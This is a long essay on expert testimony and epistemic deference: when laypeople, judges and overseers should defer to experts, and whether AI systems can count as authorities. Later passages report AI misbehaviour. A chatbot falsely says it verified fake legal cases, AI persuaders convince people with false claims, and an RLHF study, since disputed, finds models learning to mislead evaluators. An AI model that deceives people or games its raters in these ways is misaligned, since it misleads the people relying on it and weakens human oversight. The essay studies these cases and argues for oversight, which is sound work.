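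Experts' interests help a novice choose between them only when one has a stronger motive to slant the evidence than the other. The doctor may work for a contractor that the office pays, but the physiotherapist has treated the man for months and may want to help him. These motives can matter even if neither expert lies. Walton (2007), in *Visualization tools, argumentation schemes and expert opinion evidence in law*, reports that experts who will say anything for money may not be very common in court. Subtler problems include experts who present evidence selectively or slant their testimony towards the side that is paying.

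A bias that a whole field shares is harder to notice, because the people the novice asks for a second opinion have it too. Goldman suggests that researchers who compete for funding might habitually exaggerate the strength of their evidence, especially to outsiders. Marin argues in *The Appeal to Expert Opinion in Contexts of Political Deliberation* that an appeal to an expert can pass all of Walton's critical questions and still be fallacious because of a shared bias. An expert can be honest and still not see the field's bias.

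Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. Novices can check some of an expert's past answers without knowing the subject, because a statement can be esoteric (beyond their ability to judge) at one time and exoteric (within it) later. In 2000, most people could only guess whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to tell. If somebody keeps getting such predictions right, a novice can infer that this person knows something others don't. Similarly, a driver who doesn't know what was wrong with a car can tell that it starts after a repair.

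A correct answer is unlikely to be a lucky guess when there are many possible answers. If a doctor picks one medicine out of tens of thousands and the patient recovers, the doctor probably didn't guess. But the patient might have recovered anyway, so the novice also needs some idea of how untreated patients do. Once a novice has verified a few experts, she has some reason to trust the people they trained and the people they rate highly. This gives credentials back some of their value, provided the chain starts with results somebody could check.

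Novices rarely have access to experts' track records. A benefits office could help by counting how often tribunals overturn decisions that relied on each assessor's reports. The count would leave out everyone who didn't appeal, but a caseworker would still learn more from it than from an assessor's job title.

### Can outsiders always find the experts?

Voters can't assess the science behind many public policies, so they have to judge whom to believe. Anderson argues that anyone with a high-school education and access to the web can do this well enough for democracy to work. She says they should first consider expertise, which she ranks from laypeople, to scientists in unrelated fields, to people who publish research in the field, to the field's leaders. They should also look for signs of dishonesty, such as misleading statistics, and of irresponsibility, such as avoiding peer review or ignoring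 criticism. Then they should check whether the trustworthy experts agree, accepting a consensus even if a few dissent and suspending judgement if there isn't one.

She tries this out on climate change, relying mostly on Wikipedia and its links. One survey found that 97 per cent of climatologists who actively published on climate change thought human activity contributed significantly to global warming. A petition on the other side had 31,072 signatures, but only 1,400 of the signatories claimed to have a doctorate in a climate-related subject. When *Scientific American* took a random sample of 30 of those 1,400, it found one active researcher.

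People who could judge experts this way often don't. Anderson cites experiments in which Dan Kahan and colleagues showed participants photographs and impressive credentials of supposed climate authors. When an author described global warming as a high risk, 89 per cent of participants with egalitarian and communitarian values agreed that he was a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert, but only 23 per cent of those with hierarchical and individualist values did. When an author with the same credentials described the risk as low, the figures were 51 and 86 per cent respectively. Many participants seem to have let the conclusion decide who counted as an expert, which is the reverse of what Anderson recommends.

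In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, Nguyen is less hopeful that laypeople can identify experts in some fields, even if they try hard. In fields he calls obvious, outsiders can judge experts by their results. Anyone can test an axe-thrower by pointing at a target, and can trust aeronautical engineers because planes rarely crash. In subtle fields, outsiders can't tell good work from bad. Nguyen admits that he can't distinguish a good proof in number theory from mechanically generated garbage.

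An outsider can sometimes check a subtle field through an obvious one. Particle physics is subtle, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and anybody can see that nuclear reactors work. Nguyen calls a subtle field with no such connection a cognitive island, where it takes an expert to recognise an expert. His most likely examples are morality and art. He suggests that high-end finance before the mortgage crash may have been close to an island, which he calls a "cognitive swamp".

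Nguyen thinks expert advice can still be useful on an island, because somebody with decent judgement can recognise better judgement, for example in an adviser whose objections keep proving stronger than the arguments they target. But people with bad judgement will tend to choose bad advisers, who will make their judgement worse. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber, and it can trap people who are neither lazy nor dishonest. Opponents on an island also can't settle a dispute by asking the experts, because each side will pick different ones.

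This is a problem for Anderson's ladder. Publications, citations and prizes all reflect what people in a field think of each other. Astrologers could run peer-reviewed journals, cite one another, disclose their funding and reply to every critic. A layperson could then rank them from beginner to leader without learning whether any of them can predict anything. To use the ladder, she first needs a reason to think the field as a whole is reliable, and she can't get one on an island.

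Anderson could answer that climate science isn't an island, because it shares much of its physics with weather forecasting, and anyone can check a forecast against the weather. She could add that part of her method works even on islands. A report that circulated with the petition imitated the layout of a prestigious journal and included a fake volume number, and a layperson can recognise that as dishonest without understanding the science. Nguyen's best reply would be that exposing dishonest experts doesn't help a layperson identify the honest ones who are wrong. That seems right, so Anderson's method works best in fields whose results outsiders can see, directly or through another field.

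Some questions in the caseworker's file have answers that are easier to check than others. A patient can usually tell whether an operation on a damaged disc relieved the pain. It is harder to check whether a man with a bad back could keep a desk job, because assessors get little feedback on their judgements.

### Judges and jurors

Courts have long asked laypeople to judge between experts, and a court can't delay its verdict until scientists agree. Each side can bring its own experts. *Trials & tribulations* quotes the US Supreme Court's 1858 remark that opposite opinions from professed experts were available "in any amount". Saks (2023) describes a long-standing fear that jurors give experts too much weight, which is why American judges screen expert witnesses before they testify.

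From 1923, the main test for expert testimony in US courts was whether the principle or method behind it had gained general acceptance in its field. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court recommended four criteria, including general acceptance and peer review. Both depend on the opinions of other experts, so judges, like other laypeople, have difficulty telling whether those opinions are independent. Beecher-Monas (2000) argues in *The Heuristics of Intellectual Due Process* that many judges neglect the science and fall back on rules of convenience, and so exclude scientifically uncontroversial evidence and admit evidence with no scientific basis.

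Brewer argued in the *Yale Law Journal* in 1998 that judges and jurors who aren't scientists don't understand the aims and methods of science well enough to choose between competing scientists on the merits. They rely on credentials, reputation and demeanour instead. Brewer considers a choice on these grounds arbitrary because it doesn't give them adequate reason to think they have picked the scientist who is right. He thinks a verdict that depends on such a choice often lacks legal justification too, and he calls the principle that such verdicts violate intellectual due process.

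He is persuasive about demeanour, and about cases in which both sides' experts have equally good credentials. But a juror who believes a cardiologist over a dentist on a question about hearts isn't choosing arbitrarily, because cardiologists have a record of visible results and the credential is some evidence that this one shares their knowledge.

In *Complex Scientific Testimony* (1996), Joel Cooper, Elizabeth Bennett and Holly Sukel tested how much credentials influence jurors. They showed mock jurors a videotaped trial in which two scientists testified about whether PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals, could have caused the plaintiff's illness. They independently varied the strength of one expert's credentials and the complexity of that expert's testimony. Participants then reached a verdict and answered questions about the case. Stronger credentials made the expert more persuasive only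 when the testimony was highly complex. When it was simpler, participants relied mainly on what the expert said.

So Brewer's description fits the people who heard the complex testimony better than it fits the others. Relying on credentials when the content becomes too difficult is also fairly sensible, and close to what Goldman would advise. But it is worrying that experts and lawyers decide how difficult to make the testimony, since a distinguished expert with a weak argument has a motive to make it hard to follow. A videotape experiment can't show how often this happens in real trials.

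A juror also cannot look up an expert's past results, but the caseworker may be able to. She can write to ask the doctor to explain plainly why he thinks the man could sit all day. If he does, she can rely more on his explanation and less on his title.

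## When an expert's judgement should replace one's own

Suppose the doctor does explain himself, and the caseworker concludes that he is right about questions like this far more often than she is. She still doubts that the warehouse worker could sit through a working day, because her brother once damaged a disc and couldn't sit through a film. She could weigh her reasons against the doctor's judgement, giving his judgement much more weight, or set her reasons aside and believe him.

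Philosophers disagree about what a layperson should do with her own reasons once she has heard a doctor's judgement. Those who favour preemption think she should set them aside, because the judgement of a recognised authority replaces her reasons rather than adding to them. On the total evidence view, the doctor's judgement is strong evidence, but she should weigh it together with everything else she knows.

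### From commands to beliefs

The idea of preemption comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's work on political authority. A driver who accepts the authority of the law stops at a red light because the law requires it. She may be in a hurry or dread a fine, but she doesn't weigh these things before braking. Raz thought that people normally have good reason to treat someone as an authority if they will do better by following that person's directives than by deciding for themselves.

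Linda Zagzebski applied this to belief in a 2012 book. According to Lackey's *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (2018), Zagzebski thinks a layperson should let an authority "stand in for" her in the search for truth and adopt his belief without deliberating. The layperson still has her own reasons and knows what they are, but she doesn't use them. She is justified in doing this if she conscientiously judges that believing him is more likely to give her true beliefs and help her avoid false ones than trying to work out the answer herself.

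According to Keren, in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, a command can create a new reason, while an expert's opinion can only pass on the support that the expert's own evidence provides. A law that tells everyone to drive on the left gives drivers a reason to do so that they didn't have before. A doctor can't create a reason to believe something about a man's back just by saying it, and if the doctor has no good reason for his opinion, his word is misleading.

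Keren defends preemption but concludes from it that an authority must do more than outperform the layperson. He imagines that Al is very likely to get some question wrong, and that Sue, a second-year student, is slightly less likely to. Copying Sue is the best method Al has, but it doesn't justify his belief, because he has no grounds for thinking that Sue has good reasons for hers. Zagzebski accepts that, for this reason, her condition isn't sufficient. An office that adopts an AI system merely because it outperforms untrained staff may likewise lack justification for believing the system's answers.

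### The track-record argument

Raz also supplied the main argument for preemption. His example was someone who has to decide whether to sell some shares and has a financial expert's advice. In general terms, the argument is:

1. On some range of questions, the authority is right more often than the layperson.
2. If the layperson weighs her own view against the authority's, she will sometimes contradict the authority.
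3. She has no other information about when the authority is likely to be wrong.
4. So when she contradicts the authority, she will be right less often than the authority.
5. So she will be right most often if she always follows the authority.

Suppose the authority is right in 90 per cent of cases and the layperson in 70 per cent. Both answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions, and their mistakes are independent. On average, both are right on 63 questions, only the authority is right on 27, only the layperson is right on 7, and both are wrong on 3.

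If she always follows the authority, she gets 90 right. They disagree on 34 questions, and the more often she goes with her own view on those, the lower her total. She gets 85 right if she does so on a random quarter of them, and 80 if she does so on a random half. She is much less reliable than usual when she disagrees with the authority, since she is right on only 7 of the 34 questions, or about one in five.

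Zagzebski supports the argument with experiments in which subjects predicted whether a red or a green light would flash. When green flashed 75 per cent of the time, rats always chose green and were right 75 per cent of the time. People chose green about 75 per cent of the time, as if trying to match the pattern. Someone who does that without knowing which flashes will be red will be right only 62.5 per cent of the time.

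Lackey rejects the argument but understands its appeal. She imagines someone who is bad at recognising sexist remarks and has a colleague who is excellent at it. If he weighs the colleague's opinion against his own, the sexism that distorts his opinion may also lead him to give it too much weight. The caseworker has the same problem if she overrules the doctor whenever she feels strongly about her brother.

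### Recognising when the authority is weak

The third premise is the weak point. Raz states it explicitly when he assumes that there is "no other relevant information available", but laypeople often have some information about when an authority is likely to be wrong.

Suppose the figures are the same, except that the authority is right only half the time on 10 of the 100 questions, and the layperson can recognise which 10. If the authority is an AI system that misreads handwriting, these might be the files with handwritten notes. The authority gets 5 of the 10 right and 85 of the other 90, for a total of 90. The layperson is still right 70 per cent of the time. If she uses her own judgement on only those 10 questions and defers to the authority on the rest, she gets 7 of the 10 right, which brings the total to 92.

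She has beaten the authority without getting better at the subject. All of the gain comes from recognising the right 10 cases. If she had picked 10 questions at random, she would have got 7 right and the authority 81 of the remaining 90, for a total of 88. Using her own judgement helps only in cases where she is more reliable than the authority.

Lackey argues that a layperson who follows an authority except when she knows it is wrong will do better than one who always follows it. To apply that exception, the layperson has to keep using her own knowledge. Lackey adds that even a perfect case for always following an authority wouldn't establish preemption, the view that the authority's word should replace her own reasons. She could instead treat the authority's word as evidence so strong that it always outweighed her own reasons, and still give the same answers. The track-record argument is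 about which answers to give, so it can't show that she should ignore her own reasons in reaching them.

Keren finds another gap. Somebody who can't decide whether to sell shares keeps them, which has the same result as deciding not to sell, but somebody who can't decide what to believe can suspend judgement. If the layperson believes the authority only when they agree, she forms 66 beliefs and only 3 of them are false. If she always follows the authority, 10 of her 100 beliefs are false. By suspending judgement on the other 34 questions, she avoids 7 false beliefs but misses 27 true ones. Whether this is worth it depends on how much worse it is to be wrong than to have no answer.

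A caseworker can't leave a claim undecided forever. The nearest thing she can do is to refer it to a specialist.

### Outrageous advice

Lackey's more basic worry about preemption is that it can make terrible beliefs rational. Someone who grew up among white supremacists may conscientiously judge that she does better by believing what her group teaches than by thinking for herself, because the group has shaped the beliefs she uses to judge. On Zagzebski's view, her deference would then be justified. Or suppose a woman trusts her pastor on moral questions, and he tells her that women are morally inferior to men. If his word replaces everything she knows about men and women, she has no grounds left for objecting.

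Zagzebski replies with the example of a physician who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of his life. The patient can conclude that the physician isn't an authority. Lackey answers that the patient could reach this conclusion only by comparing the advice with what he already knows about pills, which is a way of weighing evidence.

In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann defends preemption but agrees that Zagzebski's reply fails. If the physician's word has reduced the weight of the patient's medical reasons to zero, the patient can't then use those reasons to reject the physician. Grundmann therefore offers a narrower kind of preemption and a different argument for it.

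He imagines Sara, a pupil who learns that, according to Einstein, it isn't true that two events are either simultaneous or not. Her everyday experience suggests that this is absurd. But Einstein had everyday experience too, and he was much better than Sara at judging what it shows about physics. If she adds her experience to his verdict, she is likely to count the same evidence twice or give it the wrong weight, and either mistake will move her away from the better assessment. Constantin and Grundmann, in *Epistemic Authority*, describe this as undercutting, the kind of defeat in Pollock's example of the red light. A layperson who learns what an authority believes has reason to think that someone better at evaluating her evidence has already done so.

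This seems right about the caseworker's brother. The doctor knows that damaged discs can make sitting painful and has presumably seen many more of them than the caseworker has, so her brother's trouble in the cinema gives her no additional reason to doubt the doctor.

But as Grundmann acknowledges, the argument works only if the layperson has no reason to believe that she has relevant evidence the expert lacks, that the expert's judgement depends on matters outside his field, or that the evidence allows more than one rational answer. He thinks these conditions usually hold when a layperson consults an expert. They are less certain to hold in a benefits office, where the file may contain letters the doctor never saw, and two sensible assessors could disagree about how much pain a person should have to put up with at a desk.

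Even when all three conditions hold, the expert's judgement replaces only the layperson's own reasons within the expert's field. She can still use logic, knowledge of other subjects, and what she knows about the opinions of other experts. In one of Grundmann's examples, five friends share a restaurant bill of €242, and one of them says that each person owes €450. The others can reject this without trusting their own mental arithmetic, because a share can't be larger than the whole bill. The patient with the pills can reason that he would have heard about it if doctors prescribed such quantities, so his physician probably disagrees with the rest of the profession.

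A person in terrible pain may also reject a physician's verdict, based on a brain scan, that he feels none. Grundmann says the patient knows about his pain by introspection, which is a different method from the physician's and a better one for this purpose. The warehouse worker therefore has evidence about his own pain that no doctor's judgement replaces. The caseworker gets that evidence only from what he tells her, and she has to assess his account as she would anyone else's.

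Grundmann accepts that if the patient lived in an isolated community with no access to other medical opinion, it could be rational for him to believe that he should take the 4,000 pills, and for members of an isolated congregation to believe the pastor. Grundmann points out that laypeople also find many true claims outrageous. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a game-show contestant picks one of three doors, hoping to find a car. The host opens another door with no car behind it and offers a switch to the remaining one. Switching raises the chance of winning from one third to two thirds, but on average 85 per cent of people in studies don't switch.

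The puzzle is a good reason not to reject expert claims merely because they sound absurd, but it doesn't make the case of the pills much easier to accept. That case shows how much Grundmann's safeguards depend on access to other sources. An overseer who sees only an AI system's one-page recommendation is about as isolated as the patient.

### When the layperson already agrees

Jäger (2016) argues in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* that preemption has especially problematic results when the layperson and the authority already agree, perhaps even for the same reasons. Suppose the caseworker has read the physiotherapist's letter and concluded that the man can't sit for long, and then a surgeon she trusts says the same. Preemption requires her to stop relying on the letter and hold her conclusion only because the surgeon believes it. Lange (2025) reports a related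 objection in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, from Katherine Dormandy and others, that preemption detaches people's beliefs from the grounds they already had.

If the surgeon later turns out to be a fraud, a caseworker who has kept the letter in mind still has a reason for her belief, while one who relied only on the surgeon has to find a new one. Lackey adds that someone who always defers has little reason to collect other evidence.

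Agreement can also be informative. In the example with 100 questions, the authority and the layperson agree on 66 and are right on 63 of those, or about 95 per cent, while the authority is right on 90 per cent of all the questions. A layperson who disregards her own opinion therefore misses a reason to be more confident when they agree.

Grundmann replies that the expert's judgement is still the safer basis for a belief, because the layperson may have reached the right answer by luck. That doesn't explain away the extra five points. His own argument about Sara gives a better answer, which is that the layperson's agreement justifies extra confidence only if her mistakes are independent of the expert's. If the expert has already properly considered her reasons, her agreement adds no more than that of a second doctor who copies the first one's report.

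So the dispute depends largely on whether the layperson has anything to add that the expert hasn't already considered. The story about her brother probably adds nothing new, but a letter that arrived after the doctor's examination does.

### Experts as advisers

Lackey prefers to treat experts as advisers. On this model, an expert's testimony is always evidence to weigh, even when it is very strong. She compares it to a trial, where experts testify but the jurors decide. If expert testimony replaced the jurors' reasons, there would be little point in having a jury.

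An adviser also has to be able to answer questions. In Lackey's example, an oncologist called Matilda tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer. A competent colleague has reviewed the scans and told Matilda the diagnosis, but none of the details. The diagnosis is correct, and Matilda may well know it is. Lackey still thinks she shouldn't assert it as an expert, because she can't respond if the patient asks how she knows. A caseworker who has read only the AI system's conclusion would be in much the same position if the warehouse worker asked why she had rejected his claim.

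Hardwig's layperson is a difficulty for this model because he may understand nothing the expert says and so have nothing to weigh against it. Lackey replies that he can still have evidence that the expert is reliable. Sometimes that evidence will be so strong, and his own knowledge so slight, that he is almost certain to defer. The reply is reasonable, but it means that her layperson and Grundmann's will often believe exactly the same things.

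Lackey is less convincing when she suggests that laypeople can identify good advisers by how clearly they explain, how well they listen and how open-minded they are. She grants that reliability also matters, but a clear and patient adviser can be wrong, and Goldman's doubts about quick, smooth replies apply here too.

### Lange's four conditions for AI systems

Applying the debate to AI, Lange thinks that some AI systems could count as epistemic authorities (whether they can is a separate question), though he expects few current ones to meet his requirements easily. He argues that the objections to preemption are stronger when the authority is an AI system, partly because many systems don't give reasons as a human expert would. A doctor who drops her own reasoning in favour of an unexplained output has no other reasoning to replace it. He also thinks that AI systems lack signs of failure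 such as hesitation. This is truer of a system that outputs only a score than of a language model, which can produce cautious wording and long explanations, though neither guarantees that the answer is right.

His most important point is that people may see a system's good statistics and assume that it has already taken their own reasons into account. Grundmann's argument holds only if that assumption is true. Sara can be sure that Einstein knew what everyday life is like, but the caseworker has to check whether the AI system received every page of the file and read them all correctly.

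Lange therefore proposes a total evidence view on which an AI output contributes to the user's reasons without replacing them. In practice, the user defers to a system that has established its reliability unless at least one of four conditions holds. Grundmann's version of preemption makes room for all four:

| Lange's condition for withholding deference | Example from the benefits office | How Grundmann can allow for it |
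|---|---|---|
| Domain mismatch: the question lies outside the area in which the system has proved reliable | Developers tested the system on back injuries, and it has assessed the man's depression | An expert's judgement preempts reasons only within the expert's field |
| Signs of unreliability: there is evidence of bias or recurring errors | The system has repeatedly misread handwritten letters | The user has lost her grounds for thinking the system more reliable than she is on such letters |
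| Conflicting authority: a comparably reliable person or system disagrees | A surgeon who examined the man thinks he can't sit for long | What other experts think is evidence from outside the field, so the user may still use it |
| Novel evidence: the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider | The man has phoned to say that his new painkillers make him drowsy | An expert's judgement doesn't preempt evidence that the expert probably lacked |

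If none of the four conditions holds, a user who follows Lange's account defers, and so does one who follows Grundmann's. The two users would approve and reject nearly all the same recommendations, even though Lange presents his account as an alternative to preemption.

The accounts would differ if the caseworker thought the system had considered all her evidence and she found no sign of a fault, but she still strongly disagreed with it. Grundmann would tell her to accept the recommendation. Lackey would let her weigh her disagreement against it, and she might occasionally reject it. Lange's definition suggests Lackey's answer, because it allows the user's own reasons to count, but his rule gives the same result as Grundmann's. At most, the caseworker might approve the recommendation with a little less confidence.

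Preemptionists have also been moving towards their critics. In *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, Hexsel defends a narrower version of preemption, on which laypeople may rationally disagree with authorities in a limited range of cases. The practical questions are how wide that range is and whether people can tell when a case falls within it.

Lange also claims that his view helps experts keep their skills, because they have to stay alert for exceptions. That is plausible, but he supports it with an argument, not measurements. If exceptions are rare, people who defer by default may stop looking for them, whichever theory they hold.

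### What an overseer adds

In the example above, the system is right 90 per cent of the time and the overseer 70 per cent. If she always defers to the system, the office makes the same decisions it would have made without her. She adds only a signature, which is close to what Harrington found in the British job centres. If she never defers, the office's accuracy falls to her own 70 per cent. If she recognises the 10 weak cases and uses her own judgement only in those, accuracy rises to 92 per cent, and wrong decisions fall from 10 in every 100 to 8.

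Lange thinks this kind of work gives a reason for human oversight that doesn't depend on moral arguments about responsibility or autonomy. Even if a system usually deserves deference, someone needs to notice when it doesn't.

Keren's account of trust shows why an overseer's position differs from an ordinary layperson's. He says parents who trust a babysitter see her trustworthiness as a reason not to install cameras around the house. Likewise, someone who trusts a speaker's word has a reason not to check all the other evidence as a precaution. A patient who wants to know what is wrong with him may do best to trust a good doctor in this way. But an office that appoints an overseer has decided to take the precaution, which is useless if she treats the system's reliability as a reason not to check. Even if the caseworker believes the system is probably right about the man's back, she still has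 to check whether it read the physiotherapist's letter.

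## Whether an AI system can be relied on as an expert

Lange's four conditions are for deciding when to stop deferring to an AI system that has already earned deference. Philosophers disagree about whether an AI system can earn deference in the way a doctor does. The answer affects whether the caseworker should ask for the system's reasons, as she would with a doctor, or ask who tested it, as she would with a thermometer.

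### Authority, expert or instrument

Rico Hauswald argues in *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* that some AI systems are epistemic authorities. He focuses on the function an authority has for the people who consult it. A system can serve that function if it answers a certain kind of question much more reliably than they can, and they can learn the answers from it. It doesn't need to hold beliefs or intend to pass them on, as philosophers usually assume an authority does. For the caseworker, this means that the arguments about preemption apply to the system as well as to the doctor, but only on questions where somebody has shown that it does better than she does.

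Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, deny that AI systems can have genuine expertise, arguing against scholars who think a system's high accuracy can oblige people to rely on it. Ferrario and his colleagues draw on virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge by the knower's intellectual abilities, and hold that an expert must understand the subject and exercise such abilities. On their view, a system might sort thousands of scans correctly without understanding why a damaged disc makes sitting painful. According to IBME's *New Publication*, a notice from an ethics institute at the University of Zurich, their account leaves AI systems, including language models, with only "weak authority" in certain contexts.

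*Experts or Authorities?* does allow an AI system to be part of an expert. When a person successfully makes the system part of their own thinking, the two can form a hybrid that is both an expert and an authority. A surgeon who knows about discs and knows where the system goes wrong might form such a hybrid with it. The caseworker presumably couldn't, because neither she nor the system would supply the medical understanding, and her signature on its recommendation wouldn't make it an expert's judgement.

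Much of this disagreement is about the word "expert". Whether an appeal is sound depends on the source's reliability, and a source can be reliable without understanding anything. But understanding helps in unusual cases. A surgeon who knows why a rule about discs holds can often see that it doesn't fit a patient with a second injury. If an AI system can't do that, somebody else has to notice the unusual cases.

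Other writers compare AI systems to scientific instruments. Duede (2022) observes that scientists often use deep learning, in which a program learns patterns from large amounts of data, much as they would use an instrument to find out something new. The comparison is attractive for overseers because hardly anyone feels rude questioning an instrument. An overseer who thought of the system this way would ask for its test records and repeat any suspicious reading.

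Duede also argues that a good track record, whether of deep learning in general or of one model, can't by itself justify believing that a model is reliable. This seems too strict for routine files that closely resemble the test files, but it makes sense for unusual ones. People know that a mercury thermometer fails below about −39°C, because mercury freezes there, but nobody has a comparable theory of which physiotherapist's handwriting a language model will misread. A good record on last year's files therefore gives little warning of where errors will start.

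An instrument normally supplies a reading and leaves the interpretation to a person. Žliobaitė (2026), in *AI in Science*, points out that AI instruments also make inferences that used to be part of human scientific reasoning. This blurs the line between instruments and agents, even if the systems have no strong agency. The points total in the recommendation about the warehouse worker looks like a reading, but it depends on a judgement about how many points a phrase like "walks with discomfort" deserves.

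In *Expertise, opacity, and trust in AI systems*, Boisseau (2026) rejects a common argument for trusting AI systems as blindly as human experts. The argument is that both are "black boxes", since a layperson can't see how a doctor reaches a diagnosis or how an AI system reaches an output. One good reason to reject it is that other doctors can question a doctor's thinking, even if a layperson can't follow it, and the doctor has to answer for mistakes.

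Koskinen, in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, sees a similar problem in research. On a widely accepted view, scientific knowledge depends on networks of trust between people who can answer for their work. Many AI applications compute so fast and in such complicated ways that nobody can fully grasp how they reach their results. Hardwig's chain of trust would then contain a link that no person understands, though it could still hold if trustworthy people had tested that link. Biologists who use AlphaFold2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, can't follow its computation, but researchers have compared its predictions with shapes measured in laboratories. The caseworker would likewise be trusting the people who tested her system, and it would matter a great deal whether they tested it on files like hers.

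In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, Majszak and Sartori (2026) reply to Boisseau that the comparison is meant to show only that AI could be a source of epistemic authority and trust, not that it is an expert. They add that something can be both a "scientific instrument" and an "expert". The caseworker's system resembles both, because it has an error rate like an instrument and can produce explanations like an expert. She needs the error rate to judge how often the system is right, and the explanation to help her check whether it read this man's file correctly.

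### Why familiar ways of judging a source fail

People usually decide whether to believe what they read online without thinking about what an expert is. Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, examines five methods they use and argues that none works properly on a chatbot built on a language model.

One way to decide whether to rely on a source is to ask whether it is an established authority. Magnus thinks a chatbot can't be one, because it has a model of how people write but no separate model of the things they write about. He calls its output "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's technical sense, meaning talk produced without concern for whether it is true. In 2023 a judge fined two lawyers for citing nonexistent court opinions generated by ChatGPT. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that it had confirmed them in legal databases, which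 it could not consult.

This part of Magnus's argument has aged worst. He discusses an experiment in which researchers trained a model only on records of Othello games and found evidence that it had an internal representation of the board. He replies that a chatbot also learns from discussions of Shakespeare's *Othello* and everything else, so any model it has of the game is merely part of its model of discourse. But a representation learned from text can still represent the board, and people can test its accuracy. Magnus's trials also used ChatGPT 3.5 in 2023, whereas many chatbots can now search databases and open the documents they cite.

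Magnus's other points hold up better. Readers often trust someone who writes like a physicist, because people normally pick up the language of physics while learning the subject. A language model can learn the language without the physics, so an expert-sounding style is now weak evidence of expertise. Readers also judge claims by their plausibility, which still helps them reject some. When Magnus asked ChatGPT about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis in the philosophy of science, it said the thesis was named after James, Popper and Lewis, which anyone could see was wrong. But plausibility isn't enough reason to accept a claim, since a plausible sentence may be a guess that the chatbot hasn't marked as one.

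The fourth method, which Magnus calls calibration, is to check a source on things the reader already knows and then trust it on the rest. This is sensible with a human source, because it would be a coincidence if the source's knowledge ended exactly where the reader's did. But ChatGPT could give a good answer about inductive risk, a well-known topic related to the thesis, and then a terrible one about the thesis itself. The caseworker could easily make the mistake of confirming the man's dates and quotations and then trusting the system's conclusion about his back. Her checks would show that the system handles dates and quotations well, which is little reason to believe that conclusion.

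Finally, people look for claims that several sources agree on. Magnus thinks that asking several chatbots, or one chatbot several times, is little better than asking once, and that someone who also consults traditional sources hardly needs the chatbot. The second point doesn't apply to the caseworker, because a system that directs her to page 87 saves her hours even if she believes only what she reads there.

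Magnus accepts that he hasn't proved that nobody can trust chatbots. He also doubts that an overall error rate could settle the matter, because results vary with the topic and the wording, and companies keep changing the systems. This is a fair objection to a single figure for ChatGPT, but it is much weaker for a benefits tool that answers the same question about the same kind of file every day, because an evaluator can hold the version fixed and count the errors.

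### Persuasion without accuracy

Style is an even worse guide when somebody has instructed a system to convince people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them whether they were talking to a person or an AI system. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points further than a chat about a neutral topic did, and the AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

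The researchers also gave participants £1 and the chance to donate any of it to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI system increased it by 21.3 pence.

The advantage seems to have come from how much the AI systems wrote. They replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI systems to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the systems did no better than debaters who had spent eight hours training against the AI. The restriction also cut the AI systems' factual claims from about 37 to about 12 per conversation.

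False claims were about as effective as true ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Participants were also as likely to feel they had learned a lot from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. Watching for bragging would not have helped them either, because the AI systems used fewer emphatic words than the humans did.

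A benefits office differs from this experiment, in which Hackenburg and colleagues instructed the AI systems to persuade, and participants discussed policies instead of checking a recommendation against a file. The effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered again five to ten months later, but that doesn't help a caseworker who decides the same afternoon. She has good reason not to treat a page full of specific claims, or her own feeling of having learned something, as evidence that the page is right.

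Training might produce the same problem even if nobody wants the system to persuade. Developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the developers adjust the first model until its outputs get high predicted ratings. If the raters approve wrong answers that look right, the training rewards the model for producing such answers.

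Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback makes small models better at convincing people that wrong answers are right. They gave 35 people three minutes to judge each answer about a long passage, and ten student programmers ten minutes to judge each program. After the training, evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs, but the outputs were hardly more correct. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41 to 65 per cent in one question-answering experiment and from 47 to 70 per cent in the other. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose from 30 to 48 per cent.

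Later work has weakened this evidence considerably. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report serious bugs in the code. In the question-answering experiments, the model that scored the answers never received the passage they were about, so it couldn't meaningfully reward correct ones. The model answering the questions received such short extracts that 86 to 88 per cent of examples lacked the information needed for a right answer. When Chandna and colleagues fixed the problems in one of the question-answering experiments, they found no support for the original claims.

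Chandna and colleagues say their evidence isn't comprehensive, and they didn't rerun the programming experiment. But the training in that experiment rewarded programs for passing just the two simplest tests, which is also much easier than being correct. The original figures are therefore poor evidence about how much ordinary training misleads people. They may still illustrate what happens when someone judges an argument without seeing the document it is about, as a caseworker does when given only the one-page recommendation.

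### Six questions for an AI output

Walton wrote his critical questions for human experts, who have qualifications, a field and a character. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026) suggests that we can keep using ideas like his by treating an AI system as if it were a human giving testimony, purely as a model for working out how far to rely on it. Each question then needs changing wherever the system differs from a person.

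| Walton's question | Version for an AI output | Who can answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Has anyone tested the system on cases like this, and how often was it right? | Only the provider or an evaluator |
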